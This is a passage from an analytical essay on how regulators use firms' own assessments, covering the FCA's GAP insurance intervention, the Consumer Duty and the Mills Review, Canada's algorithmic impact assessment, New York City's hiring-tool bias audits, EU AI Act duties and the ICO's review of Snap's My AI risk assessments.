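ASIC was still finding basic faults in determinations in 2026, when it stopped two products offered under Stratfund's Australian Fixed Income Fund. ASIC (2026) objected that the determination for one of them, the Wealthon Vault Development Fund, wrongly suggested that the fund suited people who wanted to preserve their capital or receive an income. In its first review, ASIC had already stopped a product whose determination wrongly included people who wanted an income, and in 2023 it published that example as a warning to other issuers.

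## The UK Consumer Duty and guaranteed asset protection insurance

The Consumer Duty makes British financial firms responsible for the results their retail customers get, as well as for how products are sold. It took effect on 31 July 2023 for products still on sale and a year later for those that firms no longer sold, according to the FCA's *Consumer Duty board reports* (2024). One of the first products the FCA acted against was guaranteed asset protection (GAP) insurance, which car dealers often sell alongside finance. The rules already required insurers to hold written assessments showing that GAP was worth its price, yet in 2022 insurers paid out only about 6% of GAP premiums in claims.

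### What the Duty requires

Pinsent Masons summarises the Consumer Duty as requiring firms to act in good faith, avoid foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial objectives. The detailed rules cover four outcomes: products and services, price and value, consumer understanding, and consumer support. According to the FCA's *Products and services* (2026), a manufacturer must define its target market in enough detail given the product's risks, and the design must not adversely affect groups of customers within that market. A product that suits most buyers can therefore break the rules if it harms an identifiable group.

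After releasing a product, firms must monitor the results customers get and act on any harm they find. The FCA also expects them to check whether some groups of customers get worse results than others. The board receives a report on this work every year and should challenge it as well as approve it.

The fair value assessment deals with the conflict between firm and customer by requiring the firm to compare the total price, including any commission, with the quality of the product and service. An insurer that can't clearly demonstrate fair value must change the product or stop distributing it, according to the FCA's *Product Oversight and Governance thematic review* (2024).

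Insurers had to carry out these assessments before the Duty existed. The requirement took effect in October 2021, with an extra year for existing products. Because of it, two of the Duty's four outcomes don't apply to insurance. In its letter to GAP insurers, the FCA alleged breaches only of the older insurance rules. The Duty may still have given the FCA leverage, as the law firm Linklaters thought in *Bridging the GAP*, where it called GAP an early casualty of the Duty.

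### Six pence in the pound

Suppose a woman buys a car for £20,000, mostly on credit, and a thief steals it two years later. Her motor insurer pays the car's current value, £13,000, but she still owes £15,000. A guaranteed asset protection (GAP) policy can cover the remaining £2,000 of the loan or, with more generous cover, the £7,000 difference between the insurer's payment and the purchase price.

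The FCA's letter to insurers, *Concerns about the value of Guaranteed Asset Protection ('GAP') insurance* (2023), showed that customers got back little of what they paid. They paid £308 million for GAP in 2022, at an average of £330 each. Only 1.5% of policyholders claimed, and the average payout was £608. Claims came to 6.3% of premiums, compared with 65% for motor insurance and a median of 35% across the 34 products in the FCA's data. Commission could exceed 70% of the premium. On a £330 policy with 70% commission, £231 would go to the dealer and other sellers and about £21 to claims, leaving £78 for the insurer's costs and profit.

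The payout percentage compares one year's claims with the premiums on policies sold that year, but a GAP policy lasts about three years on average. This makes the percentage misleadingly low for an insurer whose sales are growing, because many of the claims come later. The FCA acknowledged this weakness but thought the effect was too small to change its view, and a rough check supports that. If 1.5% of policyholders claim £608 each year, the cost is about £9 per policy per year, or £27 over three years, which is only 8% of a £330 premium.

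The FCA had known about the problem since at least 2014, when its market study found that insurers had paid out an average of 10% of GAP premiums between 2008 and 2012. The FCA repeated that figure when it announced the pause in sales. It had introduced rules specifically for GAP, and in 2019 it warned the industry that high commissions could mean poor value. In the second half of 2021, insurers paid out 5.2% of premiums on add-on policies and 7.8% on those sold separately.

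### The pause and the relaunch

The September 2023 letter gave insurers seven days to send their commission figures, their original fair value assessment, the latest review and the minutes of the committee that had agreed them. Insurers had 30 days to propose improvements and had to make them by 1 January 2024. A named senior manager had to sign off the response.

The FCA wasn't satisfied with the answers, and in February 2024 insurers with 80% of the market agreed to pause sales at its request. In March it asked the rest to do the same. According to the FCA's *Information on GAP policies* (2024), the pause applied where firms couldn't show how they had concluded that GAP offered fair value.

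In May the FCA confirmed that four insurers could start selling again: Fortegra Europe, Motors Insurance Company, AmTrust Europe, and Financial & Legal. Each had to demonstrate fair value, and those that resumed sales did so with "materially lower" commission. The announcement set no maximum commission or minimum payout. The FCA also said its decision reflected its view at one point in time and that insurers should keep checking.

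Sheldon Mills, the FCA director in charge of the work, said in July of that year that the changes would save customers around £70 million. The FCA's *Information on GAP Insurance* (2024) explains the calculation. Staff assumed that the payout would rise from 6.26% to around 30% of premiums, and multiplied the difference by the £308 million that customers had paid in 2022. The £70 million is therefore a projection, and a slightly odd one, because it assumes customers keep paying the same amount and get almost five times as much back. An insurer could more easily reach 30% by cutting commission and lowering the price. If claims stayed the same, the price of the £330 policy would have to fall to about £69.

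The later figures rose sharply but don't prove much yet. The FCA's *General insurance value measures data 2025* puts the payout on stand-alone GAP at 7% in 2022, 22% in 2023, 104% in 2024 and 53% in 2025. New sales fell sharply in 2024, while insurers kept paying claims on older policies. An insurer that sells £1 million of policies in a normal year and pays £70,000 in claims reports a payout of 7%. If it sells only £70,000 of policies the next year and pays the same claims, it reports 100%, though no customer has got a better deal. For this reason, the FCA's *General insurance value measures data 2024* warned that the GAP figures for that year didn't represent value. Policies sold just before the pause will keep distorting the data until about early 2027.

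### Whether the assessments or the data caught the harm

The FCA identified the poor value of GAP insurance from its outcome data. Insurers knew their own premiums, claims and commission, so they could have assessed the product honestly with little more than arithmetic, as with payment protection insurance. But most GAP insurers kept selling until the FCA asked them to stop. The FCA's *General insurance value measures data 2023* says the firms that paused had been unable to "adequately quantify" the value of the product.

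One reason may be that car dealers had so much control over the market. The FCA suspected that this control allowed them to extract high commissions. An insurer that cut commissions on its own might have lost its dealers to a rival, however good its assessment was. The FCA set the same deadline for everyone partly to avoid this "first mover disadvantage". A written record is unlikely to solve such a problem by itself, because the manager who writes it can't control what competitors pay.

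The assessments still made the FCA's job easier. The regulator had seen the low payouts ten years earlier, so the data alone clearly wasn't enough. By 2023 it could also require each insurer to produce its reasoning within a week, and the insurer had to show that the product was fair value. The FCA didn't have to prove that a dealer had misled anyone or decide what the right price was. The pause came less than five months after its letter.

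The FCA's 2024 thematic review of 28 manufacturers and 39 distributors of other insurance, such as home, travel and life cover, gives a good idea of what fair value assessments looked like at the time. Most manufacturers had assessed the products the FCA selected, but many had answered the questions in generic terms, and the minutes showed no sign of any objection. Fewer than five manufacturers could properly justify the commission they paid. Many had no controls on commission that was a percentage of the premium. At 40%, for example, a seller earns £120 on a £300 policy and £160 if the price rises to £400, without doing any more work.

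One distributor told the manufacturer that it wouldn't sell a product because it thought customers in the target market would get poor value. The FCA found no evidence that the manufacturer had recorded this or taken it into account. Some committees received red, amber and green ratings with hardly any supporting data, and some firms appeared not to notice that their own ratings suggested poor value. Other manufacturers looked only at the target market as a whole, so they couldn't tell whether some customers were getting much less for their money. Firms that withdrew or significantly changed a product did so more often for commercial reasons than to benefit customers.

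The FCA didn't independently assess whether the products were good value, so the review can't show how many poor-value products passed these assessments. But its findings make paper compliance a likely explanation for what happened with GAP insurance.

### The reviews of July 2026

In July 2026 the FCA published two further reviews of firms across the financial sector. The first, on products and services, used an October 2025 survey of 38 firms and the FCA's earlier supervisory work. The second, *Outcomes monitoring* (2026), used board reports, a survey of 56 firms and other information the FCA requested. The FCA attributes its findings to "some" or "many" firms and relies heavily on what firms told it, so the reviews are more useful as examples than as a measure of compliance.

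Some of the cases are encouraging. One firm assessed how a product would affect vulnerable customers, found that it could leave them with a large holding in one hard-to-sell investment, and changed the product. A lender noticed that customers kept their home loans for less than five years on average, which was shorter than the fixed-rate period, so it introduced shorter fixed rates. Another firm learned from distributors' reports that some customers outside the target market had bought one of its funds. Some distributors had misunderstood the definition of the target market, so the firm rewrote it and found no further such sales.

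One firm studied the applicants it had rejected and found that some of its sales channels were sending many people with too little income or savings, so it ended two paid affiliate deals. Reviewing rejected applicants is an inexpensive way to test whether advertising reaches the right people, but few firms would think to do it, since these applicants don't appear in customer surveys. Another firm, which sold high-risk products, compared customers' deposits with their declared income and closed the accounts of those who were borrowing to trade.

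But some target markets were still generic in October 2025, more than two years after the Duty began. Firms selling higher-risk products described the risks without explaining why the products suited their target market. Only some firms used a negative target market, which the FCA presents as good practice for products under the Duty. Many firms gave little reason for their choice of sales channel.

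Monitoring had similar problems. Many firms set thresholds for complaints or customer retention but couldn't clearly explain how those thresholds related to good or bad results. Some combined all vulnerable customers into a single figure, although someone with a serious illness and someone who has just lost a job may need different help. One smaller firm relied almost entirely on complaints, which would have missed the GAP problem, since a customer who never claims has little reason to complain. Boards often reviewed and approved reports without pressing for further action.

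Firms were also weak at checking whether their changes had worked. One let borrowers rearrange their loan repayments online and reported that customers and staff liked it, but couldn't show that borrowers were better off. The FCA's own examples share some of this weakness. The FCA praises a firm that used in-app chat to cut its average times for a first response from 22 hours to under two minutes, and for a resolution from four days to under three hours. That is an improvement for most customers, but it doesn't show whether the answers were right.

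Firms may not have to do all of this in future. The FCA is consulting on where the Duty applies and how to keep it proportionate, and has said it doesn't expect every firm to oversee others in its distribution chain. For GAP, the insurance rules still require the manufacturer to consider what the dealer earns.

### Eleven open investigations

The FCA opened its first investigation into a possible breach of the Duty in August 2024. Its enforcement newsletter, *Enforcement Watch 2* (2026), reports 11 such investigations open by July 2026, up from six in the previous edition. Of the 11, six concern insurance, two claims management companies, and one each a wealth manager, a peer-to-peer lender and a small financial adviser.

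The adviser's case is the closest to a missing trade-off record, because the FCA is investigating whether the firm failed to carry out or document fair value assessments. Another case concerns a travel insurer that may have "hollowed out" a policy by removing features. Such cuts can make a product poor value long after its approval, so a firm needs to repeat the assessment whenever it reduces cover. None of these investigations has yet established a breach.

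The FCA often acts without a formal investigation. One fund manager couldn't show that it was delivering fair value or actively monitoring results. It agreed to stop taking new investors and to stop charging fees to its existing funds, and is now in liquidation. The FCA has also commissioned around 30 outside expert reviews that refer to the Duty.

### Why the Mills Review kept the Duty

In July 2026 the FCA published *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)*, which examined how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. The FCA's board had chosen Sheldon Mills to lead the review, and his team drew on a survey of more than 5,000 consumers. Mills concluded that the Duty should stay. This was an insider's view, since he had helped to build the Duty, but the firms and other organisations that responded didn't ask for a different system either. They wanted clearer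 guidance on how to apply the existing one.

The main argument is that the Duty sets results and leaves the method open, so a bank must avoid foreseeable harm whether a clerk or a model makes the decision. Mills expects this to work well while people make the decisions, and to become harder to apply as they hand more of them to AI. The review describes five roles a person can have, and the table applies them to savings.

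| Person's role | Example | How well the Duty works, according to Mills |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | A customer uses AI to look up interest rates | Well |
| Collaborator | She and the AI work out a savings plan | Well |
| Consultant | The AI recommends an account and she decides | Well, with some questions about fair value and suitability |
| Approver | The AI prepares a transfer and she authorises it | Less easily, as consent and understanding are harder to show |
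| Observer | The AI moves her money within agreed limits | Under pressure, as results are hard to evidence |

In the last case, she may have given permission once, months before the AI makes a transfer that costs her money. The AI could make thousands of small decisions before she notices anything wrong. Mills doubts that one-off consent is enough, and warns that checks at a single point in time may miss changes in a model's behaviour.

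Personalised prices also make problems harder to detect. The FCA was able to spot the problem with GAP because insurers reported comparable figures for a recognisable product. If an AI system sets a different price and different terms for each customer, an average may hide people who pay more and get nothing extra. Mills recommends that the FCA use AI itself to look for patterns across firms, with human supervisors still deciding when to intervene. That seems necessary to keep the regulator's data as useful as it was for GAP.

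### Chatbots outside the FCA's remit

The Duty binds only firms that the FCA regulates. A company generally needs authorisation if it carries on, as a business, a specified activity such as advising on investments. Personal recommendations based on someone's circumstances count as regulated advice, while general information usually doesn't.

Suppose a man tells a general-purpose chatbot his age, income and debts, and asks which pension fund to choose. If the chatbot is in his pension provider's app, the provider has to comply with the FCA's rules. If he uses ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini directly, the answer may be just as personal, but it isn't clear that the developer is carrying on a regulated activity. Mills therefore asked the FCA to examine how the existing legal tests apply to these tools.

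The gap could affect many people, since about 26% of consumers in the review's research trust general-purpose AI tools for financial advice, while only about 9% use traditional regulated advice. Many consumers don't realise they may have no formal route to compensation if the AI's answer is wrong. General consumer law may help in some cases, but Mills cites the Law Commission's view that how well it works depends on the context.

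A good argument against extending the rules to every chatbot is that people who can't afford an adviser may get useful help from one, and a developer facing the full cost of authorisation might block financial questions altogether. But regulated firms complain that they can't offer similarly personal help without meeting obligations that AI companies avoid. The case for regulation would also be stronger if developers began taking referral fees or payments for placing products higher in an answer, since they could then have much the same incentive as a car dealer selling GAP insurance.

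Mills recommended that the FCA consider completing a review of its remit within three to six months, or between October 2026 and January 2027. The FCA could then change its guidance, ask the government to change the law or leave things as they are. Mills left the decision on whether to carry out the review to the FCA's board and executives, although the law firm A&O Shearman, in *Report issued by the Mills Review*, presented it as something the FCA will do.

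Mills also wants any intervention to depend on evidence, such as observed harm to consumers. That evidence may be hard to get. The FCA found the problem with GAP in figures that insurers had to report, but a chatbot developer outside the FCA's remit has no equivalent duty to report what its users did with their money.

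## Impact assessments for AI in government and hiring

To get information about automated decisions, Canada's federal government and New York City require the organisations that use them to fill in a questionnaire or pay for an audit. Both requirements have been in force long enough to have a track record. Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, predicted that such assessments would often fail to change what private firms build, but could still help governments learn how to regulate. The EU's AI Act imposes broader duties, though most do not apply until December 2027.

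### How Canada scores an automated decision

Canada's rules come from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets administrative policy for federal departments. They cover systems that make or support decisions about people's rights or interests, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit or may enter the country. The rules took effect in April 2019 but exempt systems that departments developed or bought before April 2020, according to the Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024).

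A department completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment when it starts designing a system and again before putting it into use, and must publish the final version. The assessment is a questionnaire that had about 60 questions when Selbst described it in 2021. It now has 106, with 65 on risk and 41 on mitigation. The table uses the maximum scores in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The example is an invented system that sorts applications for a disability benefit.

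| Risk area | Maximum score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 12 |
| System | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 8 | 5 |
| Impact | 52 | 28 |
| Data | 55 | 30 |
| Total | 169 | 92 |

The example scores 92 out of 169, or 54%, which puts it at Level III. If the department gets at least 80% of the 77 points available for mitigation, it deducts 15% from the risk score. With 62 mitigation points, the score falls from 92 to about 78, or 46%, and the system drops to Level II, but with 61 it stays at Level III.

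| Level | Score | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Legal advice, testing, monitoring and a way to challenge decisions |
| II | 26–50% | The same, plus peer review |
| III | 51–75% | The same, and a person must make the final decision |
| IV | 76–100% | The same, with stricter peer review and approval by the Treasury Board |

In the example, a single mitigation point determines whether a person has to make the final decision on each application. Any scoring system has thresholds where a small difference in score changes the result. They matter more here because the department scores itself and can earn mitigation points for consulting people and keeping audit trails, as well as for making the system more accurate.

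Data questions can add more points to the score than questions about the effect on people, so a fairly harmless system with complicated data can score higher than one that does more damage. The Secretariat also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option if they don't know an answer. On a risk question, a department that hasn't investigated a danger therefore gets a lower score than one that has found it. This gives departments a reason to avoid investigating, much as Coglianese and Lazer worried that firms would avoid planning because of what it might reveal.

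The score also can't represent a trade-off between groups. Suppose the benefit system saves most applicants three weeks but wrongly rejects more people with rare conditions. Both facts belong in the assessment, but a single total won't show which applicants are worse off because of the faster service. The department could explain the trade-off in its written answers about why it wants to automate, which cover the benefits to clients and to the department.

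In 2024 the Secretariat proposed questions that come closer to a trade-off record, including which clients the system would affect most and whether its effectiveness in meeting clients' needs exceeded its potential impacts. These are the right subjects, but answering the second question with only "yes" would not show how a department had weighed effectiveness against impacts.

### What departments publish and who checks it

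Completed assessments appear on the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal*. They include one for a mental health benefit for veterans and another for the part of the ArriveCAN border app that recognised proof of vaccination. Anyone can read them, unlike most of the product files that financial firms keep.

The answers can be thin, however. One federal model helps officers who process Employment Insurance claims decide where to focus. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for this model include a question about how its use will be limited to the client needs the department has identified. The department first commits to following the Treasury Board's rules, which it had to do anyway. It then says that officers randomly check claims where the model predicts no change in benefits, which is a real safeguard. A claimant whom the model sorts wrongly may never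 find out, and so would have no reason to complain. The answer would have been much stronger if it had included an error rate at which the department would stop using the model.

Some departments may not have completed the assessment at all. Selbst noted doubts about how often departments completed it, citing a 2021 newspaper report that the privacy commissioner had found National Defence skirting the rules. Late publication was also a problem. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to release the results before a system goes into production, but the Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists the timing of release among its challenges.

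According to a summary by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, people consulted for that third review asked for a public register of automated systems, stronger oversight, and better assessments that were easier to find. They also asked for an examination of whether the existing requirements worked. In late 2024, more than five years after the rules took effect, the Secretariat was still proposing a way to verify compliance. Under the proposal, a senior official would sign a report before each system went live, and the Secretariat would publish a yearly summary. Without a complete list of systems, people outside government can't tell whether a department with no published assessment makes no automated decisions or hasn't published its assessment.

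The Secretariat has adopted at least one of its 2024 proposals, which requires departments to approve their assessments when they update them. Departments must also review an assessment whenever the system's functions or scope change, and on a schedule that they choose themselves, as Dutch firms do under Article 32. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, systems at Levels II to IV get some outside scrutiny, so the score a department gives its own system also affects whether it gets that scrutiny.

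### New York City's bias audit

New York City imposed a narrower duty on private employers. Under *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which took effect in July 2023, an employer may use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish the results and tell applicants about the tools.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races, and of each combination of the two. If the tool selects 400 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women, the rates are 40% and 30%, and the women's "impact ratio" is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 warrants a closer look. The city didn't make 0.8 a minimum, so an employer can comply by publishing the 0.75 and can keep using the tool, although someone might sue under other laws.

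The ratio at least measures the difference between groups, which most target market statements in finance never did. But the audit covers only sex and race, so a tool that screens out disabled or older applicants can get perfect results. Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which could exclude a group of 99 people among 5,000 applicants. In the published audits that *Null Compliance* analysed, employers omitted 20% of the ratios for this reason, mostly those for indigenous groups.

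The city left other important choices to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules don't specify whether an audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. A tool might rank men and women equally while recruiters pick mostly men from its shortlist, and an audit of the tool alone would miss that disparity.

### Employers who decide that the law doesn't apply

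The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Consumer Reports' *New Research* article describes the three ways a tool can meet this test: its output is the only factor in the decision, its output counts for more than any other factor, or the employer uses its output to overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides for itself whether its tools meet the test.

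Suppose two companies lease the same software. One gives the software's score 40% of the weight and interviews and experience 30% each, so it needs an audit. The other gives the score and the interview 40% each and experience 20%. It doesn't need an audit, because the score doesn't count for more than the interview. Someone who applied to both would have no way of knowing about the difference.

In late 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that they and the researchers found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit. The sample consisted mainly of employers that hire Cornell students, so it probably doesn't represent shops or warehouses well. Some employers may also have sent notices only to people who applied,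 and the students didn't apply. But *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports a similarly low count of 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

The low numbers don't prove that employers were breaking the law. An employer with no public audit might use no such tool, might have decided that its tool fell outside the definition, or might be hiding an audit. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can count the employers that comply but can't identify the ones that don't. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

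The published results look suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level, and several had clients that paid for an audit and then chose not to post it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer may simply have stopped using the tool, but it didn't respond when the researchers asked.

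An employer with a bad audit result has good reason not to publish it. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year for a single violation, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more. Publishing the audit would give plaintiffs evidence for such a lawsuit, and an honest record of trade-offs would create the same problem. A "safe harbour" protecting employers from some liability for what they disclose might lead more of them to publish bad results, but applicants who had suffered discrimination would then lose part of their remedy.

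Job seekers were supposed to use the audits to decide where to apply, but the students often couldn't find one within half an hour. None of the audits included enough explanation of the figures to guide an applicant. Even with a clear ratio, applicants couldn't tell whether human recruiters were any fairer. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs to comply with the law. This limited where the tools were used, but nobody knows whether applicants were better off.

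### What the city's enforcement missed

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. This approach suits visible problems better than hidden hiring tools, because applicants rarely know that software has rejected them.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and found problems in complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Applicants presumably need a regulator most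 in those cases.

RiskTemplate's compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that, across 32 companies, the Comptroller's staff found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, while the city had found one. These may not all be violations, since an employer might have a good argument that the law didn't cover it. Still, the comparison suggests that a regulator can learn a good deal by looking properly, despite the vague definition. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

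The city has a similar weakness in its own use of AI. City & State (2026) reported in August that another Comptroller's audit had criticised the city for relying on agencies to report which AI tools they use. A city spokesperson replied that the annual report published in March had documented a record number of tools. That is progress, but a longer list of self-reported tools doesn't show how many the agencies left out.

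### The EU duties that begin in 2027

The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk in listed areas, including hiring, credit and access to public benefits. Three of the duties it imposes correspond to parts of the product governance cycle.

| Duty | Who must comply | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | The provider, which develops the system | Identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse, and reduce them to an acceptable level |
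| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Public bodies, private firms providing public services, and firms that use AI to judge credit or price life and health insurance | Before first use, describe the groups likely to be affected, the harms they face, human oversight and the plan if something goes wrong |
| Post-market monitoring | The provider | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life |

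The fundamental rights assessment is the closest to a trade-off record because the organisation must name groups and harms, but it doesn't have to state who benefits or why the benefits justify the harm. Data protection law and the EU's rules for large platforms also require risk assessments, which regulators have had to consider for My AI on Snapchat and Grok on X.

These duties have little or no track record yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that year moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules, such as lifts, the date is 2 August 2028.

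The Act does avoid one of New York's mistakes. Most employers lease their hiring tools, and neither they nor their auditors can usually see the vendor's data or model. The city could regulate only employers, while the EU makes vendors responsible for risk management. A vendor whose tool doesn't profile people can decide that the tool isn't high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow clerical task, but it must write down its reasons and give them to a regulator on request. A New York employer that decides the city's law doesn't apply leaves no such record.

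However, the Act generally doesn't require a private employer to carry out a fundamental rights assessment, even for a high-risk hiring tool. This leaves a gap, because the vendor has to consider applicants in general, but only the employer knows who applies for its jobs and what its recruiters do with the scores. Manufacturers and distributors of investments have much the same problem.

### Whether flawed assessments still teach regulators anything

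Selbst points out that only a system's developer knows which data it tried, what it trained the model to predict and which alternatives it rejected. A regulator needs the developer to document this, so the regulation depends on the developer's cooperation. But companies tend to reinterpret legal duties in terms of litigation risk and efficiency, so a vague duty can lead them to comply only on paper, even if nobody acts in bad faith. Selbst therefore expects early assessment to improve designs mainly at firms that already want to improve them.

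He is more hopeful about what the documents can do later. Even if many firms comply badly, a regulator that collects enough explanations may learn which design choices cause harm and write more specific rules. The best firms may also set a standard that others copy. He accepts that assessments probably aren't the best policy in the long run, and that some uses of AI, such as facial recognition, may need stricter rules immediately. Requiring assessments as a stopgap could be a mistake if legislators are likely to act only once.

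The documents could also help courts. Suppose an employer trains a model to predict which applicants will stay longest, and it rejects more women than men. A court may need to know whether the employer also tested a model that predicted performance, and whether that model treated women and men more equally. Without records from the time, the court would have difficulty checking the employer's account.

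New York's experience supports the pessimistic half of the argument. Employers used the discretion the law gave them, and few published anything. *Null Compliance* also finds some support for the hopeful half, since the law made some employers measure their tools and discuss whether they needed them. But the audits lack the information Selbst most wants. An impact ratio of 0.75 for women shows that a tool selects them less often than men, but not why the employer chose that tool or what alternatives the employer tried.

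Selbst's claim that partial compliance is enough also needs a condition. A regulator can learn a lot from a small sample, but not if employers choose whether to be in it. Suppose 100 employers audit their tools and half get a ratio below 0.8. If a third of the employers with good results publish them, but only one in 25 of those with bad results does, the public sees about 17 good audits and two bad ones. A legislator reading them would conclude that about 11% of tools have a problem, when the true figure is 50%.

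Most of what the city has learned so far came from the researchers and state auditors who checked up on the law. The council has since passed the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), which orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. The city could have learned some of this sooner by requiring every employer to file its audit, or its reasons for not needing one, in a central register.

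Canada's experience is a looser test of Selbst's argument, which he limited to private firms. Federal departments have no sales to lose, so they should find honest assessment easier. They still had trouble with compliance, which suggests that profit isn't the only obstacle. Departments also have deadlines and budgets, and an official who wants to launch a system has little to gain from a higher score.

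Selbst's main criticism of the Canadian questionnaire is that it relies too much on fixed questions. Knowing that a system uses personal data from several sources doesn't show whether those data made its decisions fairer, or whether better data existed. He would instead ask a department to explain its choice of data. Fixed questions are quick to answer and let a regulator compare hundreds of results, advantages that Selbst gives less weight to. The Secretariat has also kept improving the questions, but in its 2024 overview it attributes the changes to feedback and to gaps in the questionnaire, and gives no examples of lessons drawn from comparing completed assessments.

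The EU will soon face the same choice. Organisations must send the results of their fundamental rights assessments to a national authority, and the Commission's AI Office is supposed to provide a standard questionnaire. If the questionnaire is mostly tick boxes, authorities will receive many comparable forms that explain little. Written answers would take longer to complete and read. The delay to December 2027 leaves time to try both versions at a few hospitals, banks and benefit offices before everyone has to use one.

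## My AI on Snapchat and Grok on X

In 2023 Snap added a chatbot called My AI to its messaging app, Snapchat. X, Elon Musk's social network, offers Grok, a chatbot from Musk's company xAI. The law required both companies to assess the risks of such features before releasing them. Snap wrote five assessments, and the one that satisfied the British data protection regulator came almost nine months after launch. Regulators in Brussels and London are still investigating whether X properly assessed Grok before people used it to make well over a million sexualised images.

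### Data protection impact assessments

Snap's duty came from the UK GDPR, the main British law on personal data. A company that plans to use personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk must first write a data protection impact assessment. Article 35 requires the assessment to contain:

- a systematic description of what the company will do with the data, and why
- an assessment of whether this is necessary and proportionate
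- an assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms
- the measures that will deal with those risks

The assessment Article 35 requires is fairly close to a trade-off record, since the company must name the risks to people and judge whether its purpose justifies them. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, reads "rights and freedoms" as covering more than privacy. But Article 35 doesn't require the company to say whether one group of users gains at the expense of another.

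If the assessment shows that a high risk would remain despite the company's safeguards, Article 36 requires the company to consult the ICO before it starts. A rating of "medium" avoids that step, so a company that rates its own product has a reason to prefer that rating, much as Canadian departments have a reason to choose the lower-scoring answer.

The legal standard for a good assessment is modest. In a 2019 case against South Wales Police, the High Court said that an organisation must use reasonable judgement based on reasonable enquiry, and that it fails to meet the standard if its approach is demonstrably false or clearly lacking.

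### Five versions of Snap's assessment

My AI answers questions using technology from OpenAI. Snap called it an "AI best friend" in one internal document. Snap first considered such a feature in January 2023. It released My AI to paying subscribers on 27 February and to all UK users on 19 April. Snapchat had 21 million monthly users in the UK that May, according to the ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023).

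The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) gives the dates of all five versions:

| Version | Date | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| First | 24 February 2023 | Snap launched My AI for subscribers three days later |
| Second | 13 April 2023 | Snap released it to all UK users six days later |
| Third | 19 May 2023 | The ICO formally demanded every version that day |
| Fourth | 26 May 2023 | Snap sent this version to the ICO that day |
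| Fifth | 22 November 2023 | The ICO had threatened to halt My AI in the UK 47 days earlier |

In each of the first four versions, Snap recorded that the risks would be "compounded" for users aged 13 to 17. It rated harm to them as probable and significant, and the overall risk as high. Unlike most PPI lenders, Snap had named the group that later worried the regulator. But the two versions it wrote before the releases contained no additional safeguards for teenagers.

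The ICO provisionally found other gaps. Snap hadn't assessed the risks of advertising to teenagers, or the chance that they wouldn't understand what My AI did with their data. It also hadn't explored the risks of handling sensitive information, such as details of users' health, on a large scale. Snap often gave its conclusions as single words in a table, without reasons.

One of the safeguards Snap had documented also stopped matching the app. It was a notice telling users not to share confidential or sensitive information with My AI. In May 2023 Snap moved that instruction to a support page without recording why, although there was evidence that users were sharing such information.

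Snap could have learned more about teenagers from the subscriber release. They made up about 25.5% of its daily active UK subscribers in March 2023, but about 35.5% of My AI's daily users between 1 March and 18 April. The periods don't match exactly, but a teenage subscriber was roughly 1.6 times as likely as an adult one to use My AI on a given day. Snap could have used this figure to set a review trigger before opening My AI to everyone.

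In all four early versions, Snap rated the risk to teenagers that remained after its safeguards as "high" and "accepted". That rating should have obliged Snap to consult the ICO before launch, but the company didn't do so. Snap said staff had made a mistake. A senior executive said in a signed statement that meetings between 22 and 24 February had settled on "medium", and that nobody noticed the error in later versions.

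The ICO noted some inconsistency in Snap's account but accepted it, and so cleared Snap of failing to consult. The explanation still reflects poorly on the document. For almost nine months, the assessment in force recorded that Snap had accepted a high risk to children, and through four versions apparently nobody who worked on it read that line closely enough to object.

The ICO met Snap on 20 April, the day after the full release, and then asked informally for a copy of the assessment. Snap declined, calling it a "live document". After the ICO formally demanded it, Snap sent the earlier versions with parts blacked out, and did not supply complete copies until 5 June.

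### What changed in the document and in the app

On 6 October 2023 the ICO issued a preliminary enforcement notice, proposing to stop Snap from using UK users' data for My AI until it produced an acceptable assessment. Snap contested the notice and, on 22 November, submitted the fifth version of its assessment.

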